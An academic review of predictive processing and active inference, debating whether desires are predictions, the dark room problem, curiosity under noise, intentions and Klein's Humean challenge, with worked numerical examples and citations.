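Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, varied the size of rewards independently of their probability. Participants' happiness followed their errors in predicting probability, which they needed for learning, and not their errors in predicting reward. This supports a link between feeling and learning. But at least in this task, variables irrelevant to learning also influenced participants' behaviour without affecting their happiness.

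### Danger, sacrifice and abstract goals

Kiverstein and colleagues use thrill-seeking to show that inherited first priors are not enough to explain motivation. Habit does not explain a first parachute jump either. The rate of progress in resolving prediction errors explains it better, because a jump produces large errors that a capable jumper can resolve quickly. *Surfing uncertainty with screams* applies similar reasoning to horror films, arguing that people seek out uncertainty and take pleasure in resolving it. If this is right, thrill-seekers should prefer dangers they can learn to handle and get bored with those they have mastered. But it would also mean that the jumper puts her body at risk for the sake of rapid progress.

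Self-sacrifice is harder to explain. Suppose a mother runs into a burning house to save her child, expecting to die. Her bodily first priors should keep her outside. On the wider view, she also expects herself to be a protective parent, and leaving the child would violate that expectation more than entering the fire would violate her bodily priors. Yet if she dies, neither her body nor her way of life will continue, so it is hard to see how she could be acting to maintain them. A planning model can give her a preference for a future in which the child lives. Many of these models define preferences over the agent's own observations, which misdescribes her because she does not expect to be there to observe anything. A preference over states of the world fits better, but it has little to do with keeping her own states within bounds. Natural selection may well explain why parents have such preferences,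 but not in terms of the parent's survival.

Pezzulo and colleagues claim only that goals ultimately emerged because they satisfied some internal drive. They accept that goals can become independent of the needs they grew out of. For example, someone may look for a fancy restaurant without being hungry, and gambling can become a goal that harms the gambler. The bodily account is therefore more plausible as an explanation of how motivation originated than of what motivates a person now. A mathematician may first have enjoyed solving problems because it won her the approval of people she depended on, but that does not explain why she still works on proofs.

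Counting her work as a first prior helps only if we can identify first priors by some means other than observing what people do. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because her working is the evidence for the expectation that is supposed to explain it. The original argument for high precision doesn't carry over either, since core temperature hardly varies but people often skip coffee and change jobs. Habits are also not always wanted. Pezzulo and colleagues discuss rats that, after long training, keep pressing a lever for food they no longer find palatable. A smoker trying to stop has a habit that conflicts with a desire, and someone who longs to emigrate wants to leave much of her established life behind.

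Extending first priors beyond bodily needs therefore partly explains why people defend their routines, but it mostly just renames many other motives. It could explain more if it led to predictions of its own. For example, if habits have the same status as bodily needs, interrupting one should cause arousal and discomfort like those of hunger. The effect should depend on how established the habit is, even when the person would rather be rid of it. Kiverstein and colleagues do not propose a test of this kind.

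## The case for keeping beliefs and desires apart

Bodily needs and feelings may explain where some wants come from, but not whether a want is itself a prediction. Several philosophers and psychologists think it is not. They hold that a theory of behaviour needs one kind of state for how things are and another for how the creature would like them to be. The dispute is partly about what to call the components of a model and partly about how many components the model needs, which is a question about mechanism.

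### Why predictions may not be enough to motivate

Klein argues that attempts to explain motivation by predictive coding alone either get behaviour wrong or require calculations that no creature could carry out. As Junker and colleagues present the argument, the difficulty is clearest when a creature chooses between actions. An agent that represents value can weigh how good each result would be against how likely it is. An agent with only predictions has to predict which action it will take, and because the right action depends on the circumstances, its predictions need long lists of conditions. For example, it has to predict that it will eat when hungry unless a predator is near or the food smells rotten.

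Suppose ten circumstances matter to an agent, and each is either present or absent. They can combine in 1,024 ways, and the agent might need a separate expectation about its behaviour in each. If it instead gave each circumstance a value and added these up, ten numbers would be enough. An eleventh circumstance would double the number of expectations but add only one value. Defenders can reply that a generative model doesn't have to store such a list, because it can work out its expectations from a few general rules. But those rules would have to give avoiding a predator priority over eating, and a set of priorities looks a lot like a record of what matters to the agent.

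Klein also argues that people who act on false predictions should hallucinate. On most versions of predictive coding, people perceive whatever the brain's best current hypothesis predicts. If a woman reaches for a cup because her brain predicts that she is already holding it, she should therefore hallucinate the cup in her hand, which Klein calls absurd. Wiese replies that the misrepresentation is brief and usually unconscious. This may be a good enough answer for a reach, but it is less convincing for a goal that someone pursues for months.

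Klein is also unimpressed by the appeal of explaining everything with one kind of state. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, needs very few states and symbols, but only because its users encode each problem in a complicated way. Its simplicity is no reason to think that minds work like a universal Turing machine.

In an unpublished 2020 letter, Klein describes a related problem with relying on error signals. Suppose someone opens the front door and sees an elephant in the living room. If the error signal indicates only that the brain's guess was wrong, the brain may need many more guesses. If the signal carries the full difference between the guess and the elephant, it uses as much bandwidth as a description of the elephant. Creatures often have to act faster than repeated guessing allows, such as when a lion approaches.

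Klein accepts that error signals are sometimes worth using despite their drawbacks. In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn from a single number, the difference between the reward it received and the reward it expected. This works because judging a solution is often easier than producing one. But this kind of learning requires a reward signal, which strict predictive processing doesn't include.

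### What is probable and what is valuable

Yon and colleagues distinguish belief-like states, which track what is probable, from desire-like states, which track what is valuable to the agent. Neither has to be conscious or resemble a sentence, so a pattern of activity in the visual system could be belief-like. They think a single state cannot be both because precision is zero-sum, which means that giving more weight to a prediction gives less to the evidence against it. A prediction strong enough to work as a desire would therefore be too insensitive to evidence to work as a belief.

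One example is a person reaching for a mug. A single state cannot represent both that the hand is by their side and that they want it to be on the mug. Active inference proposes that the brain avoids this conflict by discounting signals from the arm until the movement has succeeded. Yet people can monitor a reach while they make it and correct it if something disturbs it.

Miller Tate's theory allows for some of these corrections, because evidence can still change predictions about the mug's position. The theory has more trouble explaining corrections when something pushes the arm, because the brain then needs the signals it is supposed to be discounting. Spinal reflexes still use those signals and could make part of the correction, but not any part that depends on seeing where the hand has gone. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not separate beliefs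 from desires, and deny only that this is true of every level.

Yon and colleagues also cite clinical evidence. Some people with drug addictions feel strongly compelled to take a substance they expect to be unrewarding, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are weaker evidence for two kinds of state than they first appear. Yon and colleagues describe the addict's "wanting" as an expectation about future actions and "liking" as an expectation about pleasantness. A defender of the one-state view can accept both expectations, because they are about different things. The cases do count against the simpler idea that people act only when they predict the result will be pleasant or useful.

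The critics can also point to theories that already keep beliefs and desires apart. Junker (2025) explains in *How We Think* that Bayesian decision theory and reinforcement learning assign a probability and a value to each possible outcome of an action, then favour actions with the highest expected value. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a noodle bar is open and values a meal there at 10. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that a fish restaurant is open and values a meal there at 5. The expected values are 6 and 4.5, so she goes to the noodle bar.

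If she then hears that the noodle bar often closes early, her estimate might fall to 0.3 and its expected value to 3. If she instead remembers that its noodles once made her ill, their value might fall to 3 and the expected value to 1.8. Either way, she now goes to the fish restaurant. But if a friend brought her a bowl of the same noodles, she would be glad of it only in the first case. An agent that stored only the expected values could not make this distinction without relearning something.

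Junker and colleagues note that the empirical success of these theories gives some support to the Humean view. The support is limited, partly because some reinforcement learning methods store only a combined figure for each action, though even those methods receive reward as a separate signal.

### Utilities and prior preferences

A more serious difficulty is that theorists can often translate decision theory into active inference by treating an outcome's utility as a prior preference, much as Da Costa and colleagues derived preferences from rewards. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the theory with reinforcement learning, concedes that the contrast between seeking reward and matching prior preferences is in one sense false, because each can be read as the other. According to *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), planning as inference is a "notational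 variant" of Bayesian decision theory as long as the utilities and the probabilities coincide. In that case, an experiment that confirmed one theory would also confirm the other.

The number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome can be called a utility or a prior preference, and the choice is only a matter of wording. Under either name, it is separate from the agent's estimate of what will actually happen. A commuter whose train is late four days out of five can still want it to be on time every day. If a single probability had to represent both her expectation and her preference, she would have to either expect the train to be on time or want it to be late.

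The usual justification for equating desires with beliefs is evolutionary. Ancestors who spent much of their time in harmful states left fewer descendants, so we may have inherited the belief that such states are improbable. This is plausible for freezing or starving, but hardly plausible for late trains, which our ancestors never encountered. The dispute becomes about mechanism when one side proposes a single store for both beliefs and desires and the other proposes two stores that can change independently.

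### Two theories under one name

Using this test, Junker and colleagues find two theories in the predictive processing literature. The first, which they call optimistic predictive processing, has only predictions and relies on optimistic priors to drive action. The second, which they call preference predictive processing, scores policies by expected free energy and so adds a separate store of preferred outcomes. They argue that both critics and defenders have often treated the two as one theory and assumed that predictive processing as a whole must reject the Humean theory.

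An agent that prefers to see red and dislikes seeing blue illustrates the difference between beliefs and preferences. At first it does not know what colour each part of its world is. It explores, finds blue everywhere, and correctly learns to expect it. This changes its beliefs, in matrix *A*, but not its preferences, in matrix *C*, so it still wants to see red.

The preference could matter later. Suppose the agent prefers red to blue by 0.9 to 0.1. When every policy leads to blue, each has a risk of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.303, so the preference gives the agent no reason to choose one over another. If a door then appears that leads to red half the time, going through it has a risk of about 0.511, and the agent chooses it over staying put about 86 per cent of the time. The preference had no visible effect until the agent could act on it, much as a prisoner may want to leave a cell for years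 before the door is unlocked.

An agent with a single expectation about colour could not behave like this. If the expectation of red were precise enough, the agent would not learn that its world was blue. If it were less precise, the agent would learn this and stop looking for red. Giving the agent two expectations, one about the colour here and one about the colour it will eventually find, would amount to giving it two stores, because the second expectation would have to survive all the evidence that changed the first, and the agent would have to compare them to decide what to do.

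Junker and colleagues conclude that preferred outcomes function as desires, because the agent judges its policies against them and they are independent of what it believes about its surroundings. The formula for risk supports this conclusion, because if the outcomes forecast under each policy always matched the preferred ones, the risk would be zero for every policy and the agent could not use it to choose between them.

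Some researchers describe active inference as separating beliefs and desires less fully. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare it with control as inference, a reinforcement learning method that keeps the agent's model of the world accurate and represents its goals with an extra variable, which indicates whether each step was optimal. They describe active inference as biasing the model towards valuable outcomes instead of adding this variable. They show that the two methods differ in more than notation. Their version of active inference rewards a plan for the information it is expected to provide, while control as inference encourages only random exploration but favours states that are easy to observe accurately.

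How a designer builds value into a model affects the agent's behaviour. However, even an agent with the biased model has to compare its preferences with a separate forecast. The preferences are part of the generative model in name, but the agent uses them as a standard, not as its estimate of what will happen.

### Whether a preference is a belief about the future

In their 2022 textbook *Active Inference*, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston write that using expected free energy gives the agent an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences. Preferring a course of action then means having a belief about what one will do and encounter. They acknowledge that replacing value with belief looks strange to anyone used to reinforcement learning, which separates the two.

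Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution over states, and that whether such a distribution should change to fit the world depends on how the agent uses it. This removes a possible objection to the textbook. Lundh (2026), in *Book review*, doubts that bacteria can have beliefs about the likelihood of events, but a bacterium could presumably have a state that a probability distribution describes. The reply also makes the textbook's claim less interesting, because if every probability distribution counts as a belief, we learn little about how a preference works by calling it a belief.

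Lundh points out that the book itself distinguishes a descriptive side of inference, which accounts for the agent's sensations, from a prescriptive side, which brings about the sensations the agent prefers. Lundh reads this as an apparent acknowledgement that values do not reduce to beliefs.

Parr and colleagues make one suggestion with real consequences, that an agent plans successfully because it is optimistic and that a failure of this optimism may correspond to apathy. If so, someone who no longer expected to get what she wanted would stop wanting it. On the Humean view, she might stop trying because the effort seemed pointless, but she could still want it and take an unexpected chance to get it. The agent in the blue world does this, even though it runs on the textbook's mathematics. How discouraged people respond to new opportunities is a question about mechanism, and the answer does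 not depend on what anyone calls a belief.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark offer a more radical defence of the one-state view in *Controlled Optimism*. They hold that desires and predictions are not essentially different, and that direction of fit is a constant negotiation that depends on how confident a person is of reaching the expected state. In their example, a child who sees herself as a maths whiz discovers she isn't very good at maths and revises her expectations, so what had been a goal becomes more like a belief.

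This describes one child well, but another might get the same marks and ask for a tutor. She has accepted the evidence and still wants to be good at maths. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that a person's beliefs are a mixture of optimism and evidence. If the child's optimistic estimate of her ability is 90, the estimate from her marks is 50, and the two are equally precise, the mixture is 70. That overestimates her present ability and understates her goal. Her prediction could instead be about next year, as Clark would suggest. But she may think she has only a 30 per cent chance of reaching her goal and still want it a great deal, so how much she wants it and how strongly she expects it need separate numbers.

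Van de Cruys and colleagues also reply that the charge of emptiness applies to their critics. They argue that saying people give to charity because they want to be charitable explains very little, and that theories with both beliefs and desires are hard to falsify. They have a point, since an observer can explain almost any action by inventing a suitable desire. But precision can be misused in the same way if the only evidence that a prediction was precise is that the person acted on it. Both kinds of theory need an independent measure of the state they use to explain the action.

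Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer took a more conciliatory position in 2022. According to Junker and colleagues, the three identify terms in the expected free energy formulas that play the role of desires in everyday psychology and have the right direction of fit. They think this holds even if one accepts the free energy principle. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly treats preferences as what the agent wants and the rest of the model as what it takes to be true. An observer can then ask whether an unexpected action came from a mistaken belief or an unusual preference.

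This agreement between the formal theory and everyday psychology bears on mechanism only if the theory's terms correspond to separate parts of the agent. Friston has described the free energy principle as leading to a "desert landscape" in which goals, rewards and desires disappear. Junker and colleagues reply that if the principle is only an "as if" description, which could fit rocks and oil drops as well as people, it leaves open whether desires exist. Klein similarly thinks that the principle may escape the problem of motivation, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real creatures, which could still have motivational states of various kinds.

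Everyday psychology may not commit people to any particular mechanism either. In *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, Dewhurst argues that our ordinary ways of talking about minds are broadly compatible with predictive processing, despite an apparent conflict over whether beliefs and desires are distinct mental states. If so, people could keep explaining each other's actions by what they want, whichever theory of the brain turned out to be right.

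### The price of a single kind of state

Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing cannot both have few constructs and explain every aspect of agency. Its strict version has only one kind of state, but it cannot easily explain some of what agents do. The version with preferences explains more, but it resembles the theories that predictive processing was meant to replace. Yon and colleagues see a similar trade-off in distinguishing predictions about the world from predictions about possible actions. They would welcome the distinction, but think it would separate animals from simpler things such as viruses, which also minimise error but do not predict the future. Error minimisation could then only partly unify the sciences of mind and life.

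The choice may be less stark than this suggests. The strict version is more complicated than it looks, because predicting a person's behaviour from the single construct in *Beyond desire?* requires knowing its precision and its position among other predictions as well as its content. Active inference with preferences added also still differs from its rivals, because it scores plans partly by the information they would provide.

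Klein's worry about predictions that are too firm to revise need not apply to desires if they are separate from beliefs. An account of how preferences change would therefore make it clearer whether to keep the two apart.

### Ties, intentions and the strongest desire

An agent with separate beliefs and desires may also need intentions to choose between options it likes equally. In the philosophical example of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and has no reason to prefer either. People face milder versions of this problem when they choose between holidays or dishes on a menu. Junker and colleagues argue that optimistic predictive processing cannot explain how anyone makes such choices, because the competing predictions would be equally precise. Michael Bratman's influential answer is that we arbitrarily form an intention to take one option, and that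 this intention guides our further planning.

A defender could reply that a hidden expectation or random noise in the brain always settles the choice. Junker and colleagues object that both replies imply the options were never equal. The first also relies on inferring a person's preference from her choice, so the two could never differ. The reply about noise seems stronger than they allow, because chance can affect which option is selected without changing the value of either. Someone who tosses a coin between Lisbon and Naples does not come to like one of them more. In the planning models, policies with equal scores already have equal probabilities, and the agent picks one at random.

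It is harder to explain why the choice lasts. Suppose a woman picks Lisbon at random and still likes both cities equally. If she chose afresh on each of the next seven days, she would have less than a 1 per cent chance of picking Lisbon every time. She could hardly arrange time off or agree to meet a friend there. Buying a ticket would give her a reason to stick with Lisbon, but people usually settle on a plan before they pay for anything.

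On Bratman's view, an intention tends to keep a question settled, so if she intends to go to Lisbon, she may not compare it with Naples. Some philosophers think that beliefs and desires can explain everything about intentions, and she might stick with Lisbon because she also wants to be consistent. But that desire would only add weight to Lisbon, so she would still compare it with every offer for Naples she saw. Junker adds in *How We Think* that long-term planning requires stable intentions, and that a wandering mind can threaten this stability by turning up reasons to reconsider. A wandering mind can also support a plan by finding ways to carry it out.

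Planning models could represent intentions in two obvious ways. Friston and others have proposed that intentional behaviour aims at preferred hidden states, and they describe these preferences as prior beliefs that the agent will bring those states about. Junker and colleagues doubt that such beliefs differ enough from ordinary beliefs and desires. An intention could instead be the policy that the agent has selected, but the selection follows from the agent's beliefs and preferences, so this again reduces intentions to beliefs and desires. Neither proposal by itself explains why an agent would stop reconsidering, and a planner that rescores its policies at every step is, if anything, built to reconsider constantly.

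Acting against one's strongest desire raises a similar problem. Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette more than anything else but keeps to a resolution to stop. In optimistic predictive processing, the most precise prediction determines action, so whatever the smoker does must be what she was most motivated to do. An agent whose preferences are separate from its beliefs sometimes chooses the worse of two policies, but only by chance (about 27 per cent of the time when their scores differ by 1). Such a choice is a lapse, so it doesn't explain how the smoker keeps to her resolution.

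Some of this disagreement is about words. If "strongest" means "whichever desire wins", then by definition nobody can act against her strongest desire. The claim has more content if the strength of a desire is how strongly the person feels it. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes affective desires, which are closely related to pleasure, from goal states, which many philosophers confuse with them. The smoker could then feel a strong affective desire for a cigarette while her goal of stopping controls what she does.

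Van de Cruys and colleagues say that a hunger striker's social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than the signals from her body, which could explain why she doesn't eat. But if precision also determines how much those signals affect her experience, her hunger should fade as her resolve grows. Presumably, though, many hunger strikers remain painfully hungry for days. To explain that, the theory has to allow the signals to lose their influence on her actions while still making her feel hungry. An intention could control her actions without making her any less hungry.

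## Why a prediction-minimising agent would leave a dark room

The dark room problem is the best-known argument that prediction alone cannot motivate anyone. Almost nothing happens in a dark, silent room, so an occupant can predict each moment almost perfectly. An agent whose only aim was to minimise prediction error should therefore look for such a room and stay there. Most animals don't do this, and people find long periods without stimulation hard to bear.

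*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room objection as a cluster of related concerns. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out that two of them need different answers: why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't seek out an empty environment, and why it goes looking for new environments. A creature that stayed for life in the first pleasant meadow it found would raise only the first question.

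### How the objection developed

The dark-room objection is older than the articles that made it well known. According to the 2009 paper with the mountain-car simulation, quoted in a comment on *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, friends and colleagues invariably reacted to the theory by bringing up the dark room.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston's answer depends on the difference between the entropy of a stream of input, which measures how variable it is, and how surprising the input is to a particular model. Suppose a model gives darkness a probability of 0.1 at any moment and gives 0.225 to each of four daylight scenes. Input in the room never varies, so its entropy is zero,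 but each moment of darkness carries a surprise of about 2.3. Outside, the four scenes come up equally often and in random order, so the entropy is about 1.4, but the average surprise is only about 1.5. The room is therefore more surprising to this model, even though its input varies less. This holds only while the model's probabilities stay the same. If the occupant learned that this room is always dark, the surprise would fall towards zero.

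Thornton objected that if agents can have any model, the principle of minimising surprise fits any behaviour. Thornton imagines four robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. Each receives an image with a pink blob in one corner. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. The second does nothing, because it expects blobs. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth works out that the blob is an elephant on the pitch and flees.

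Friston replied that evolution, or a designer, would keep only the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Some animals live in caves, and for them a dark room would hold no surprises. Clark agreed that selection narrows the choice of model. But he noted that many species live in the same wood, each adapted to it differently, so the environment alone does not determine one best inhabitant.

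In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone argued that the standard replies still risked explaining nothing. Two groups of defenders answered, and Sun and Firestone responded to both.

### Hunger and the well-supplied room

Hunger would drive the agent out of a dark room only if the agent also had an optimistic prior of being fed. Without that prior, hunger is easy to predict. As Klein puts it in a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, the occupant will get hungrier and hungrier and then die. A model that forecast this correctly would have no error to remove. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that the prior is needed, and give the example of a body that goes on expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine.

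A prior about glucose can explain why the agent leaves the dark room, even though the prior has nothing to do with rooms. The agent leaves because it also knows that the food is somewhere else. The same prior implies that it will stay if someone brings it meals.

That implication is a problem for the reply. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature comfortable. The room would satisfy all the occupant's first priors, yet Sun and Firestone doubt that anyone would stay, and they are surely right about most people. Hunger explains why people leave a room to eat, but not why they leave one that meets all their bodily needs.

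The reply can reasonably assume that evolution gave the animal a prior expectation of being fed. Any explanation of why an animal is eating takes some of its nature for granted, and a Humean likewise assumes an innate desire for food. But natural selection would favour that desire as readily as an innate prediction of being fed, so an appeal to evolution does not show which of the two the animal has.

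### Expecting to explore

Friston has also given a reply that covers the Homeostatic Room. People do not expect to spend their time in dark rooms, so being in one is surprising in itself. Sun and Firestone concede that this would get the agent out, but they worry that the same reasoning could explain anything. For example, it could explain dancing by saying that we predict we won't stay still.

Sun and Firestone compare explanations that appeal to an agent's predictions about itself with a dispute over behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all behaviour, and said that people who talk to themselves or play music alone are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky answered in 1959 that this was either false or so flexible that it would fit whatever people did. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to explanations based on predictions about oneself.

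Unlike the prior about glucose, a prior against lingering in dark rooms nearly restates the behaviour it has to explain. Evolution can make it more credible, because biologists can compare species. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a bat, unlike a person, might well expect long periods in the dark. Comparing species helps explain a broad tendency to roam or to hide. It is much less useful for explaining why someone would leave the Homeostatic Room for hikes or friendships, since people differ so much in which of these they care about. Sun and Firestone give the example of an ascetic, for whom an optimistic prediction would be a day of solitary meditation. They argue that we already have to know what a person wants to know which predictions count as optimistic for that person.

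Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that their account is testable because, once a theorist has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything it does must follow from reducing error over the long term. They also offer some evidence that optimistic predictions exist. When patients confidently expect pain relief from a placebo, the effects reach as far down as the spinal cord, and they vary when experimenters change the patients' confidence. This evidence isn't circular, because the experimenters control the expectation. However, it shows that expecting relief reduces pain, and doesn't establish that expecting to do something, such as go on a hike, makes people do it.

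In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, Fisher and Hohwy (2024) try to define optimism more precisely, as a cost function that strongly favours taking an opportunity over missing one. Optimists should then be less averse to losses and engage more with their surroundings, and the paper reports this pattern in a study of rats treated with psilocybin. An agent with this cost function would have a general reason to leave the dark room. The paper calls the cost function a belief, but it is still much like a desire. Fisher and Hohwy also say that the wishful thinking built into active inference is neutral, so an agent can equally well "wish" for doom and act to confirm it.

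That neutrality leads to another problem. If predictions drive action, Sun and Firestone ask, why don't pessimistic predictions fulfil themselves? A man who expects to drink too much on a night out may leave most of his cash at home to prevent it. On the simple account, his prediction should make him drink more.

An agent that plans using expected free energy avoids this difficulty because its forecast is separate from its preferences. Suppose the man predicts a 0.8 probability of drinking too much with a full wallet and 0.3 with a nearly empty one, while his preferred probability is only 0.1. The risk is about 1.36 for the first plan and 0.15 for the second, so he leaves the cash behind precisely because he expects to drink too much if he takes it. Only theorists who are willing to give the agent preferences as well as predictions can use this answer.

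### Plans that bring information

Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent should accept more prediction error now to have less later. It leaves the room because what it learns outside will help it predict. They say the reward for information in expected free energy arises naturally from the mathematics and was not added to solve the dark-room problem. But *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which three of these four researchers wrote the same year, argues that the reward does not arise naturally from the mathematics.

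*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still defends the derivation, tracing the score to the physics of self-organising systems, but *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) finds that the standard definition needs an additional approximation.

Even if the derivation succeeds, the information term does not always give the agent a reason to leave the room. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* considers a version of the score without separate preferences. If the agent's inferences are exact, this score equals the uncertainty of the observations it expects minus the information it expects to gain. Suppose a sign outside the room points left or right with equal probability. The sign's direction has an uncertainty of 0.693 nats, and reading it provides 0.693 nats of information, so reading the sign scores zero. Staying in the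 dark also scores zero, because it involves no uncertainty and provides no information, so the agent has no reason to prefer either option.

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that prefers whatever its own world model makes likely, averaged over its possible actions. This agent's expected free energy equals an information gain, so minimising it would lead the agent to avoid learning and stay where it expected the least surprise. In the paper, changing a scaling parameter makes the agent explore.

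The agent's preferences therefore matter a great deal. In 2022, Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer used simulations to show that an active inference agent can leave a dark room for different reasons, and to separate the drive for information from the drive for reward. A small calculation, using illustrative numbers that are not from their simulations, shows how the two drives can differ.

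An agent in a dark room can stay, go out and read a sign, or go to a kitchen where it knows there is food. It can observe darkness, a sign pointing left, a sign pointing right, or food. An agent with no preferences assigns each observation a probability of 0.25. One that prefers food assigns it 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and one that prefers the dark assigns 0.7 to darkness. The table shows how likely each agent is to choose each option.

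| Agent | Stay in the dark | Read the sign | Go to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| No preferences, already knows what the sign says | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Prefers food | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Prefers food, already knows what the sign says | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| Prefers the dark | 70% | 20% | 10% |

An observer who saw only that an agent had left the room could not tell whether it left out of curiosity or for food. Telling the agent beforehand what is written on the sign would help to distinguish the two, because this removes its curiosity but not its interest in food. The table also shows that curiosity stops motivating the agent once it has nothing left to learn. If it also has no preferences, it is indifferent between the dark room and anywhere else. An agent that likes the dark enough will usually stay there even when it still has something to learn.

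The information term assumes less of what it is meant to explain than a prior against dark rooms does, because it isn't specific to rooms and it predicts where the agent will go and when it will lose interest. Natural selection could well have favoured curiosity in creatures whose surroundings change. But if the term doesn't follow from minimising prediction error, then curiosity is a second motive, and solving the dark-room problem this way means dropping the claim that a single aim is enough.

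The term also fails to explain much of what people do outside the dark room. Sun and Firestone give the examples of someone who replays a favourite song and a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-planned trip, neither of whom will improve their future predictions much by doing so. They also complain that nobody has said whether "long-term" means a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain riding rollercoasters or reading poetry in detail, and they put more weight on its predictions about things like eye movements. A preference for the song or the trip would easily explain both cases, but that explanation would rely on the preference rather than the term.

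### Curiosity and noise

Curiosity can create the opposite problem. An agent rewarded for meeting things it cannot predict may never stop watching something random. Pathak and colleagues (2017) gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in the wind, which never loses interest because it can never predict their movement exactly.

Expected free energy deals with this by rewarding information instead of error. Suppose a broken screen shows left or right at random. Each flicker carries a surprise of 0.693 nats, however long the agent watches. But if the agent knows the screen is broken, it learns nothing about any hidden state from a flicker, so the information gain is zero. If the agent starts with no idea how often each side comes up, the first flicker should give it about 0.19 nats of information. After a hundred flickers, evenly split, the next one should give it only about 0.005.

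Some scores that reward exploration lack this protection. The alternative that Millidge and colleagues propose rewards varied observations, so it would give the broken screen the same bonus of 0.693 as a sign that the agent could learn from.

In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) compared the two kinds of curiosity in reinforcement learning agents. Each agent controlled a simulated duck in a T-shaped maze. The nearby left exit always gave a reward of 1. The right exit was farther away, behind an obstacle, and gave 0 or 10 with equal probability, averaging 5. An agent had to pass up the easy reward to discover the better exit.

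Some agents received a bonus for prediction error and others for "hidden state curiosity", which measures how much an observation changes the agent's internal estimate of its situation. The researchers also varied whether agents got a bonus for acting unpredictably, and included a baseline with no bonuses. They trained 360 agents of each of the six types for 500 episodes, both in an ordinary maze and in one where walls near the worse exit changed colour at random on every step. Since the rewards at the exits stayed the same, differences between the types came from the bonuses.

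The baseline agents did worst and tended to settle on the first exit they found. Agents with both curiosity and the bonus for unpredictable action did best. The flickering walls significantly reduced the success of agents with prediction error curiosity, and some of them went round in circles looking at the walls. The walls did not measurably harm agents with hidden state curiosity. The same difference between the two kinds of curiosity appeared in a series of larger mazes where the correct exit moved from side to side.

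Tinker and colleagues found their settings by extensive trial and error, and they say that how the curiosity weight affects resistance to noise needs more study. They also capped hidden state curiosity at 1, which may have made distraction less likely.

The formal protection also has a gap, because it depends on what the agent counts as a hidden state. If the agent treats each new position of the broken screen as a fact about the world, looking at the screen resolves uncertainty every time, and the information gain stays at 0.693 for every flicker. Tinker and colleagues' agents may have avoided this because they learned their internal states by predicting the next observation, and the colour of a wall at one step did not help predict the colour at the next. A person who checks the football scores every few minutes does fall into this pattern, although she may also care who wins.

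## Whether an agent can learn what to want

Whether a simulated agent left the dark room depended largely on its preferences, which never changed. People, however, come to like olives, lose interest in football, or go off a drink that once made them sick. If desires are predictions, these changes in preference must be revisions of predictions. But the theory explains how desires move people to act by saying that some predictions resist revision.

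### Thirst and contaminated water

Klein (2021), in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, turned this tension into a dilemma, which Junker and colleagues set out with the example of contaminated water. An agent predicts that it drinks water when it is thirsty. To get to the tap, the agent has to keep this prediction while it is thirsty and not yet drinking. Otherwise it could remove the prediction error by concluding that it doesn't drink when thirsty. But if it learns that the water is contaminated, it should give the prediction up.

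Suppose an agent predicts that it will drink when thirsty because it drank in 95 of 100 bouts of thirst. If a drought then leaves it thirsty another 100 times without a drink, its estimate falls from 95 per cent to about 48. Had it started with 9,500 drinks in 10,000 bouts, the estimate would fall only to 94 per cent. But if the water were contaminated and someone stopped the agent from drinking it 100 times, the larger tally would also keep the estimate at 94 per cent, and the agent would still be driven to the tap. No size of tally can preserve the drive to drink in a drought and also remove the drive to drink contaminated water, because the agent cannot tell the two sets of missed drinks apart.

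Learning that the water is contaminated gives the agent a reason to drop its prediction that it will drink, but isn't evidence against that prediction. Bayesian updating depends on how well a prediction fits what happens, and an agent that drinks bad water and falls ill has still done what it predicted. The drought does contradict the prediction, but gives the agent no reason to drop it.

A defender could have the agent predict that it will drink when thirsty unless the water is contaminated, but this condition needs exceptions too. Boiling makes some contaminated water safe but doesn't remove lead, and a person dying of thirst might reasonably drink the water anyway. Besides the long lists of conditions it already needed in order to act, the agent needs rules about which experiences should change the prediction. A stomach ache should change it, unless the ache came from eating fish, but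 a drought shouldn't. Junker and colleagues find it implausible that creatures come pre-wired with expectations for nearly every such case. On the Humean view, the agent can value tap water less than bottled drinks without changing its other beliefs.

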